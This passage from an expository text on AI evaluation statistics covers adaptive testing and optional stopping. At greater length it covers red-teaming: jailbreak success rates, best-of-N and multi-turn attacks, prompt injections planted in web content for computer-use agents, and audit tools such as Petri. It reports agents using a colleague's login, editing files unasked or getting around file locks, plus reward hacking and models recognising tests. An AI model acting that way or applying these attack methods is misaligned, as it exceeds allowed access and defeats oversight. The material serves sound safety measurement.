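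These weights work only if every item has some chance of being selected. If the tester in the earlier example drew only hard items, the easy ones would have no chance, and no weight could make up for their absence. The hard items contribute 0.2 × 30%, or 6 points, to the overall rate. Since the model might succeed on all the easy items or none of them, the results alone would show only that the overall rate was between 6% and 86%. The range is narrower when the missing group is small. If the untested items make up 5% of the bank, they can change the rate by at most 5 points.

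One remedy is to draw a fixed share of the items uniformly from the whole bank. If each draw has a 10% chance of being uniform, every item is at least a tenth as likely to come up as it would be under random sampling, so no weight can be much above 10. The standard adaptive test instead considers only the most informative item, or the best five, at each step, so every other item has no chance of being selected. Weighting therefore cannot correct its raw percentage, and its ability estimate depends entirely on the calibration.

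### Benchmarks built from one model's mistakes

To prevent a benchmark from becoming too easy, some developers keep only the items that a particular model failed. This practice, called *adversarial filtering*, handicaps that model in any comparison with other models.

Suppose two models, A and B, each solve 700 of 1,000 candidate items. Both solve 600, A alone solves another 100, B alone solves a different 100, and neither solves the remaining 200. If the developer keeps only the 300 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 33%, although they did equally well on the full set. Rerunning A with some randomness in its answers would raise its score above zero, because some of its failures were bad luck, but would not remove the disadvantage. A later version of A that makes similar mistakes would have part of the same disadvantage.

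Filtering also raises the share of items with a wrong answer key. If 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong key and a strong model fails 100 items including those 20, then a fifth of the items are faulty once only the failed ones are kept. The models that do best on the faulty items may be giving the same wrong answers as the key.

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, automated this kind of search. One model read a target model's answers, proposed a weakness and wrote new questions to test it, and the method kept only the questions that the target got wrong. The researchers say that scores from such tests are hard to interpret, so they used the failures to describe each model's weaknesses in words. Questions aimed at strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, were generally hard for weaker models too. The exception was forecasting, where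 questions aimed at o1-mini were easier than those aimed at much weaker models, perhaps because o1-mini was itself a poor forecaster. The difficulty of a filtered benchmark therefore depends on which model supplied the failures, and that model's general reputation doesn't reliably predict it.

Developers can reduce the handicap by filtering with models that are neither in the comparison nor closely related to any model in it. In the example, keeping the items that either A or B failed would give both models the same score, 25%, but would favour a third model with different weaknesses. It is safer to also score every model on a random sample of the original candidate items. If A trails B on the filtered items but not on that sample, the filter probably caused the gap.

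### Stopping when the result looks good

Earlier answers can also determine when a test ends. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models once, after 1,000 items, with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If the evaluator instead compares them after every 100 items and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%. Ten separate experiments would raise it to 40%, but here each comparison includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated. If the evaluator could keep adding items and comparing forever, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

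*Optional stopping* also exaggerates real differences. With 100 items and scores near 50%, two models' scores must differ by about 14 points to be significant if their errors are independent. An evaluator who stops at 100 items because the difference is significant will report a lead of at least about 14 points, even if the true lead is 5.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of items in advance. An evaluator who wants the option to stop early can instead plan how many times to check the results and use a stricter threshold at each check. With ten equally spaced checks, the evaluator can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring, at each check, a result that chance would produce only about 1.1% of the time.

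*Anytime-valid* methods let the evaluator check the results after every item. In one such method, the evaluator bets that model A is better than model B, using only the items that exactly one of them gets right. The stake starts at 1, and the evaluator multiplies it by 1.5 each time A is right and by 0.5 each time B is. If the models are equally good and the items are a random sample, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. If A is right on three quarters of these items, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 23 of them.

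Stopping once an estimate is precise enough is less risky, because the decision depends on the uncertainty and not directly on whether the result is favourable. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed-length test would have been longer than needed early on or too short later. Ling and colleagues caution that early stopping saves few items when models are close, since separating them may take almost the whole benchmark.

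A valid stopping rule does not correct for biased selection. If the evaluator keeps returning to topics where B has failed, A will win most of the disagreements even when the two models are equally good across the bank, and the bet will favor A only because of how the items were chosen. The evaluator must either draw the items for that comparison at random or account for the selection probabilities in the bet.

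## Counting attempts in red-teaming success rates

Red-teamers usually try each harmful request until the model gives a harmful answer or their attempts run out, and then report the *attack success rate*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that this is the share of harmful requests that eventually got through, not the share of attacks that worked. A request that gets through on the fiftieth attempt counts as much as one that gets through on the first, so testers can raise the rate just by making more attempts.

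*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports success rates per task and per attempt for a test in which people repeatedly refined their attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. They averaged 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. Against a version of the model trained to resist such attacks, they averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks and 0.4% of attempts. Because they made more attempts per task against the trained version, comparing the per-task rates probably understates how much the training helped.

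### Two systems that fail equally often

As with resampling, if each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred. Success rates based on different numbers of attempts, *k*, therefore estimate different quantities, even when the model, the request and the attack are the same.

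Requests differ in *p*, so the success rate for a whole test is the average of the formula's result over all the requests. Applying the formula to the average *p* overestimates the rate unless every request has the same *p*, because extra attempts add nothing for requests that have already succeeded and little for those with almost no chance.

Safety testing has counterparts to the two models that each solved 20% of their tasks on the first attempt, one consistently and one by chance. The *patchy* system always answers the same fifth of the harmful requests and refuses the rest, while the *erratic* system has a 20% chance of answering any harmful request each time someone makes it.

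| Attempts per request | Patchy system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |

If every user asks once, the two systems produce the same number of harmful answers, so casual misuse poses the same risk with either. But they need different defences against persistent attackers. Limiting retries doesn't protect the patchy system, because the requests it answers get through the first time. The company deploying it can find those requests by testing each one once, then train the model or build a filter to block them. Until it does, anyone who learns which requests work can rely on them.

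The erratic system has no such list of weak spots, and almost any request will get through if the attacker keeps asking. Suspending an account after two refused requests would limit the success rate to 36%, provided attackers can't simply open new accounts. Watching for repeated refusals would also help, since an attacker needs five attempts on average. If one harmful answer could do the damage and the attacker can recognise it, the company should plan around the 89% figure.

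A test must ask each question at least twice to tell these systems apart. The patchy system gives the same result both times, whereas the erratic system gives one refusal and one harmful answer on 32% of requests. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times against GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked but some worked fairly often, and a single round of testing would have hidden this spread.

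The spread also makes it possible to predict what happens at large budgets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how *p* varies across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *F*(*n*) is the share of requests that have resisted *n* attempts, then for large budgets

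*F*(*N*) ≈ *F*(*n*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>a</sup>

where the exponent *a* is small when many requests have a *p* close to zero. If 30% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, about 12% should resist 1,000, so the success rate would rise from 70% to 88%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

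They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Their formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from refusals. It also assumes every request has some chance of success, so it can predict too high a rate when some requests never get through.

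### Comparing like with like

In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and *measurement validity* requires that each rate be a sound measurement of its own quantity. They liken a failure of coherence to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix.

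The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. On the open model Llama 2 13B Chat, a method that varied the model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established method that optimised the wording of the prompt. The first method drew 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful. The second drew one response, after 500 steps of optimisation. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, drawing 392 responses raises the chance of at least one success to 98%, so the gap does not show that varying the settings is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring the optimised method on 392 of its own 500 prompts.

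They then tested whether the sampling settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings and rose only at the most random ones, while the rate for the best of 49 climbed as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which made the model less like the patchy system and more like the erratic one. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response rate also rose with randomness, so the settings had some effect there even without repeated attempts.

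In a separate experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat received 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. An earlier study of 17 attack methods, which also gave each about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% is also weak evidence of danger, because some of the requests were barely harmful. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken the policy if the model had complied. Still, an attack that succeeds on 60% of requests in 50 tries has not been shown to work better than sending each request unmodified 50 times.

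Attacks that unfold over a conversation are even harder to compare, because each comes with its own rules for retrying, backtracking and starting again. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five of them on 159 harmful requests. Under its own rules, an attack could have up to 50 exchanges with the model. Under common rules, it had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart. The researchers also rescored the results, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

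| Attack | Own rules, own judge | Common rules, own judge | Own rules, three judges | Common rules, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Once all the attacks faced the same rules and judging, CoA fell from first place to third, FITD fell from second to last, and Crescendo rose from last to second. CoA lost 35 points under the tighter rules and 60 under the stricter judging, so an equal budget alone would not have made the comparison fair.

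### When the judge is wrong

The judge is usually another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Let *r* be the true success rate for single attempts, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

*tr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the first system's answers, and *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 on the second's. The second system would look considerably less safe only because the judge flags its answers more readily. An evaluator who knows *t* and *f* for a system can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by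 *t* − *f*.

In practice, judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, since an attack that produces garbled answers may also produce more false alarms.

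Retries make a false alarm by the judge more likely, just as they make a false acceptance by the grader more likely in a capability test, and red-teaming often allows many more attempts. If the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 39% of requests after 50 attempts at each, and on 98% after 392. A judge accurate enough for a single attempt may therefore be useless for a hundred, so someone should read the answers it counted as successful attacks.

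### Adapting to refusals

Many attackers read each refusal and revise their next attempt. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded on 35% of requests in a single turn and 86% within five turns, and attributes the increase to adaptation. But five independent attempts at the single-turn rate could succeed on up to 88% of requests, so, as with the forecasting results in *TFRBench*, the increase alone doesn't show that feedback helped.

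*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares adapting an attack with repeating it. The researchers ran each of 100 requests for help with cyberattacks 20 times, giving an attacker model up to ten turns per run. After each turn, it received feedback on whether its attempt had got past a monitoring system and whether the target had given a harmful answer. If *M* of a request's 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, the researchers estimated that repeating that first turn *T* times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *M*/20)<sup>T</sup>.

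Averaged over the requests, repetition did better than adaptation at every budget above one turn. This held even after an automated search improved the attacker's instructions, raising its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Adaptation did better only when the attacker could also see examples of successes and failures from other runs, and the margin was negligible.

The true advantage of repetition was probably larger than these estimates, because the formula is biased downwards when *M* comes from only 20 runs. For a request that succeeded once in 20 runs, the formula gives a 40% chance of success in ten repetitions, while the unbiased pass@k formula gives 50%.

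Adaptation may add so little partly because revised attacks are often no better than the originals. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested five methods that repeatedly revise a prompt, using four small open models. When they drew 50 responses to the prompts from each stage, only one method had clearly improved on its first prompt, and another had improved slightly. One revision step also took as much computation as 35 to 392 extra responses. Shifting computation from revision to extra responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

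*Red-TTT* (2026) also found that two methods of refining attacks did worse than independent attempts with the same budget. An attacker that updated its own weights during the test did much better, succeeding on 23% to 69% of the requests that a fixed-weight attacker had failed on after 120 queries. A second fixed-weight run would have succeeded on some of those requests by luck, but in the case the researchers plotted, the fixed-weight attacker's success rate levelled off while the learning attacker's kept rising.

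The strongest evidence for adaptation without retraining comes from attacks on agents that operate a computer. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, planted instructions in web content that an agent would read while doing a job for its user. After each failure, a second model worked out what had blocked the attack and added a general lesson to a shared library. The control arm also had ten attempts at each of 50 cases and varied its attacks, but it did not learn from failures. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the planted instruction and also finished the user's job. A program checked both on the machine, so the score did not depend on a language model's judgement.

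| Agent | Ten attempts, no feedback | Ten attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% |

Across the three agents, feedback raised the number of successes from 26 to 53 out of 150, far more than chance explains. Xiong and colleagues also report that successful attacks needed an average of 1.2 to 3.2 attempts, depending on the agent, compared with 2.1 to 6.3 for another method that refines its attacks. This second comparison is less reliable because each method's averages leave out the cases where it failed, and the other method's averages come from only seven, four and three successes. Both methods are also adaptive, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster adaptation is than repetition.

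The budget of ten attempts per case also understates the attacker's experience, because all 50 cases shared one library and the first attempt on a late case could draw on hundreds of failures on other cases. In a further experiment, the researchers froze the library and made a single attempt at each of 50 new cases, with and without it. The library raised success from 28% to 48% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Extra attempts cannot account for these gains, because each case got only one attempt in each condition.

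The results of Kramár and colleagues and of Xiong and colleagues are compatible. Kramár and colleagues' attacker mostly learned from its own failures on the same request, and may have become stuck on variations of a bad idea, as the programming models did when Verma showed them their failed programs. Xiong and colleagues' attacker saw what the agent had done and any reasoning it returned, and could apply a lesson from one case to all the others. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters most. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an adaptive attack is stronger than a repeated one, or that repetition can adequately replace a skilled attacker.

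### Reporting a curve with a baseline

Red-teamers should report the success rate as a curve over the attack budget, next to the curve for repetition without feedback. Here are invented results for 200 requests:

| Attempts per request | Repetition | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 31% | 33% |
| 20 | 48% | 61% |
| 100 | 60% | 82% |

If a report gave only the adaptive attack's rise from 12% to 82%, readers could attribute all 70 points to adaptation. Repetition alone accounts for 48 of them, and adaptation adds the other 22. Readers can also use the curves to estimate success rates for different kinds of attackers. A company that reliably blocks users after five refusals can expect a success rate of about a third whether or not attackers adapt, and the two-point difference at that budget could easily be chance. Adaptation matters a good deal when an attacker can make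 a hundred attempts.

The choice of baseline depends on the claim. To show that an attack works better than just asking, testers should compare it with the unmodified request, sent the same number of times. To show that adaptation helps, they should compare the attack with repeated attempts at its first step, generated afresh each time, as Kramár and colleagues did. This baseline serves the same purpose as the resampling arm in a capability test. One batch of 100 independent attempts per request is enough to calculate the whole repetition curve with the pass@k formula. In an adaptive attack, the order of attempts matters, so testers have to run the whole attack several times to see how much its curve varies.

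Both curves should measure the attack budget in the same unit. An attempt might be one message, a whole conversation or a fresh start with a new strategy. For the same number of attempts, a method whose attempts are conversations can send many more messages than one whose attempts are single messages. Zhang and colleagues recommend fixing and reporting the numbers of turns, retries, exchanges and strategies. If revising an attack takes much more computation than resending it, testers should also plot success against computation. They should state what feedback the attacker received and whether the attacker carried lessons from one request to the next. If they chose the attack because it had scored best on these requests, the curve will be too high, and they need to estimate the success rate on new requests.

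A curve is also less likely to mislead than the average number of attempts to first success. Suppose one attack succeeds on 10 of 100 requests, always on the first attempt, and a stronger attack succeeds on the same 10 on the first attempt and on 40 more on the sixth. The average over successful requests is one attempt for the weaker attack and five for the stronger, so the stronger attack looks slower. Their curves are level through the fifth attempt, and from the sixth onwards the stronger attack's success rate is 50%, compared with 10% for the weaker.

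## Separating the search for failures from the estimate of how common they are

An attack curve shows what a determined attacker can get out of a system. One success is enough to show that a failure can happen, but safety claims often depend on how often it happens. Testers who use the same search to find failures and to estimate how common they are will get the estimate wrong, because they keep the prompts that worked, and some of those worked by luck.

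### Luck among the best prompts

Suppose testers write fifty prompts, each with a true success rate of 10%, and try each one ten times. Any one prompt has a 7% chance of succeeding at least three times, so the chance that at least one of the fifty will is 1 − 0.93<sup>50</sup>, or about 97%. In nearly half of such searches, the best prompt succeeds at least four times. Averaged over all searches, the best prompt scores 35%, three and a half times its true rate.

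Real prompts differ in strength, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine, but the search results can't show how much. A two-stage procedure can:

1. Search freely. Testers may rewrite prompts, drop weak ones and follow up anything that looks promising.
2. Freeze the prompts worth confirming, along with the model version, its settings, the judge and the number of new samples.
3. Run every frozen prompt on new samples in fresh contexts, and report only these results as success rates.

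With 200 new samples, the winning prompt in the example would score about 10%, give or take 4 points. Testers who confirm five prompts should report all five, not just the best. If the search produced an adaptive attacker instead of a fixed prompt, testers can freeze its instructions and stored lessons and run it on new requests, as Xiong and colleagues did with their library.

Drawing new samples does not remove a judge's errors. A search favours prompts whose responses the judge wrongly counts as successes, as well as prompts that break the model. The judge will probably make the same mistake on new responses in a similar style, so people should read some of the confirmed successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* plots success rates both when the final judge picks the best of many responses and when a separate model picks it. Letting the final judge pick can only raise the rate,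 because a request then counts as a success if any response satisfies that judge. Judges also need fresh contexts. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) gave models the same checking task alone and after various short exchanges, and found that having just audited and repaired another solution made them more lenient.

### Retesting after a fix

Developers can make the opposite error, and overestimate the system's safety, if they collect the prompts that worked, train the model or a filter to block them, and then rerun the same prompts. In the example above, prompts that succeed at least three times in ten tries have an average success rate of 32% in the search, which would fall to 10% on a rerun even if the developer had changed nothing. Rerunning the prompts before the fix to confirm their success rates avoids counting this drop as an improvement,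 but a filter could still block the exact wordings and let every paraphrase through.

OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well this set predicts whether a type of disallowed content will become more or less common after a new release. In the 13 cases where the rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the set predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about as well as a coin toss. The researchers also had the new model write the next reply in a random sample of ordinary conversations, and this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. Thirteen cases are too few to measure the advantage precisely, but the result suggests that prompts chosen for old failures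 are a poor guide to whether a new model will misbehave more or less often.

Attackers also adapt to a fix. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that stronger adaptive attacks broke through defences with reported attack success rates near zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that tested eight defences against instructions hidden in material an agent reads, and got past all of them. The benchmark tests each defence against a fixed attack, an attack that testers developed against a different agent, and an attacker who adapts to the defence for up to ten rounds. Comparing the three results shows how much of a defence's apparent strength depends on attackers not having met it before.

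A developer can build a similar comparison into a retest by setting aside some of the discovered failures before starting on the fix. These results are invented, and all the success rates come from new samples:

| Prompts | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the developer used to make the fix | 40% | 2% |
| Failures from the same search that the developer set aside | 40% | 18% |
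| Failures from a new, equally long search of the current system | 40% | 35% |

A report that gave only the top row would suggest that the developer had nearly eliminated the problem. The middle row shows that the fix partly carries over to similar prompts. The bottom row shows that an attacker who starts again does almost as well as before. Once the developer has studied the failures in the middle row, the next retest needs new ones.

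### When the auditor is another model

Language models now do much of the searching. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program in which an auditor model holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools the model calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has since taken over its development from Anthropic.

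Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different message, which helps it find failures but makes it hard to tell from the scores how often those failures occur. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the starting scenarios could plausibly elicit the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

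Anthropic's companion tool, Bloom, is meant for measurement. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to generate many scenarios around it. Bloom reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. This resembles separating search from confirmation, but in its usual mode Bloom's evaluator still adapts to the model's replies and continues until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns. The reported rate therefore measures how often a particular evaluator can elicit the behaviour within a particular number of turns.

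The choice of evaluator can greatly affect the results. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, then tested whether Bloom could tell it from the ordinary version. The two versions' scores differed by about 6 points on the ten-point scale with most evaluators, but by only 1 with GPT-5. In another test, which ranked four Claude models by their bias towards themselves, changing how much the evaluator reasoned changed the order of three of them. For comparisons that need identical conditions, Bloom can instead send every model the same single message.

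What the auditor knows also affects the score. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for *reward hacking*, which they defined as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They gave some auditors the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target model on it. This raised the average score in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, although the targets had not changed. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditors had apparently learned more about what kind of trap to set than about how their target behaved. The increase did not recur when the researchers used a different description of reward hacking.

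### Whether the auditor led the model into it

A model may cause harm in a long conversation because it was already disposed to, or because the auditor steered it there step by step. The simplest check is to send the last request without the preceding conversation. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that the last request alone reproduced the result in more than half of successful two-turn attacks. When the last request works alone, the evaluator can treat it as an ordinary prompt and measure its success rate on new samples.

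If the last request doesn't reproduce the failure when sent alone, the earlier conversation may have led the model to fail, or the request may make no sense without it ("now do the same for the other one"). In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) preserved the request's meaning by replaying the same user messages and replacing only the model's earlier replies, each with "Acknowledged". Any change in the final answer therefore came from removing what the model had said. Because this also shortened the conversation, they ran a control that repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply.

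Their experiment measured performance on tasks such as programming and mathematics, not safety. Replacing the earlier replies raised scores by an average of 0.069 on a 0-to-1 scale when the replacements were short and 0.068 when they were long, so conversation length was not the cause. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and at least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. That share is partly due to the search itself, because the researchers chose poor results and then looked for any edit that helped. An evaluator who uses this method on a harmful conversation should replay both the original and the edited version many times.

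Another approach is to tell the auditor to observe the model instead of trying to make it fail. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave such an auditor the first part of a real coding session and had it continue as the user for up to three exchanges. They ran 100 sessions for each combination of three models and three situations:

| Situation | What the judge counted | Range across the three models |
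|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user asks only questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| The file that needs editing is locked | Getting around the lock | 87–94% |

Even with a neutral auditor, the rate depended largely on the situation. The 87–94% rate applies only to sessions where an agent encounters a locked file. If one session in 500 involved a locked file, about 0.2% of all sessions would include this failure. It was also unclear whether the agents understood the lock as a prohibition. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against editing locked files, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and to 13% for Kimi K3.

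A neutral auditor can also make a model look too safe by never giving it the chance to misbehave. In some of the login tests, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials. If a model came across the credentials in 20 of 100 sessions and misused them in 6, it misused them in 6% of all sessions but 30% of those where it could have. The evaluator should report both rates.

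Lim and Neo's human check also shows why the judge's definition has to stay fixed. The judge counted any change to a file while the model was answering a question, but the human checker did not count changes to comments and documentation. After Lim and Neo weighted the results for how they had chosen the ten transcripts, only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts met the checker's narrower definition. Switching definitions between search and confirmation could therefore nearly halve the rate even if the model had not changed.

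Realism checks address a different worry, that the model behaves unusually because it recognises a test. One measure is the *realism win rate*, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a judge mistakes the audit for the real conversation. Lim and Neo's continued sessions scored 42%, close to the 43% for the real sessions they came from, while audits that Petri wrote from scratch scored 29%. Petri 2.0 instead has a separate model flag implausible messages so that the auditor can rewrite them before the target sees them. Together with more realistic scenarios, this lowered the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. Improving individual messages may not be enough. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that the shape of the story and the harmful scenario itself still made audits recognisable.

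Researchers disagree about whether realism changes the failure rate. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change reward hacking. Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor a real codebase lowered reward-hacking scores from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The models may have behaved better in a realistic setting, or the codebase may have made the auditor less inventive. Slater and colleagues also reran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios. The drop was clear in three of four pairings on Slater's ten-point scale but not significant on Kissane's yes-or-no scale, so coarser grading may explain part of the disagreement.

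A conversation that reliably produces harm is a real finding, even if an auditor had to steer the model there and few users would follow the same path. Suppose testers freeze the user's messages, replay the conversation 50 times, and get a harmful result in 45. If one conversation in ten million takes this course, a service with a billion conversations a day will produce about 90 such failures each day. An attacker can also follow a rare path on purpose. The argument is weaker when the auditor invented something that could not happen, such as a tool returning contradictory results, because the failure may then occur only in the simulation. Testers should report how reliably the conversation produces harm separately from how often such conversations occur.

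### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Estimating how often a failure occurs in use requires a sample that resembles use, and the sample must be large if the failure is rare. OpenAI had its models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations, and noted that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Even if none appeared, a service with 100 million daily conversations could still have 3,000 failures a day. If *n* independent samples contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

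Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from this kind of replay with the model's behaviour after release. They cut recent ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and graded the simulated replies and the later real ones with the same fixed instructions. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 types of misbehaviour and froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The least accurate GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the test software differed from the live service.

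Assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the replay. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 types. Among the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a developer most needs a forecast, it was closer for 8. Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, though these gave less accurate estimates. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in either source. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimates with importance weights.

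Another option is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability *p* that each test request produces the harmful behaviour, even when *p* was far too small for a failure to show up in a few tries. They found that the highest *p* rises with the number of requests, and that each tenfold increase in that number multiplies −ln *p* by roughly the same factor. For example, suppose the highest *p* is about 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the highest *p* will be about 4.6% among 10,000 requests and 13% among 100,000.

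Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest requests in sets of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Relying on only ten requests makes a forecast sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test set. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

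An evaluator with access to a model's internal probabilities can make a rare failure common, measure how often it then occurs, and work back to the original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this for a small model fine-tuned to write secure code. In one task, the model must write code that compares two secret tokens without the time taken revealing anything about them, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. Two thousand samples typically contained no failures, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't provide an estimate of it.

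They compared the fine-tuned model's probabilities for each next token with those of the original model, then pushed the probabilities back past the original by an adjustable amount α. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the original is at 0, and higher values make the failure more common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, or 12%. The estimated failure rate at another setting β is

*P*(β) = *P*(α) × exp((β − α)*s*)

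where *s* is the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. The token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as α increases, so the evaluator can calculate *s* from the same batch of failures. If *s* were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.12 × e<sup>−8.25</sup>, or about 3 in 100,000.

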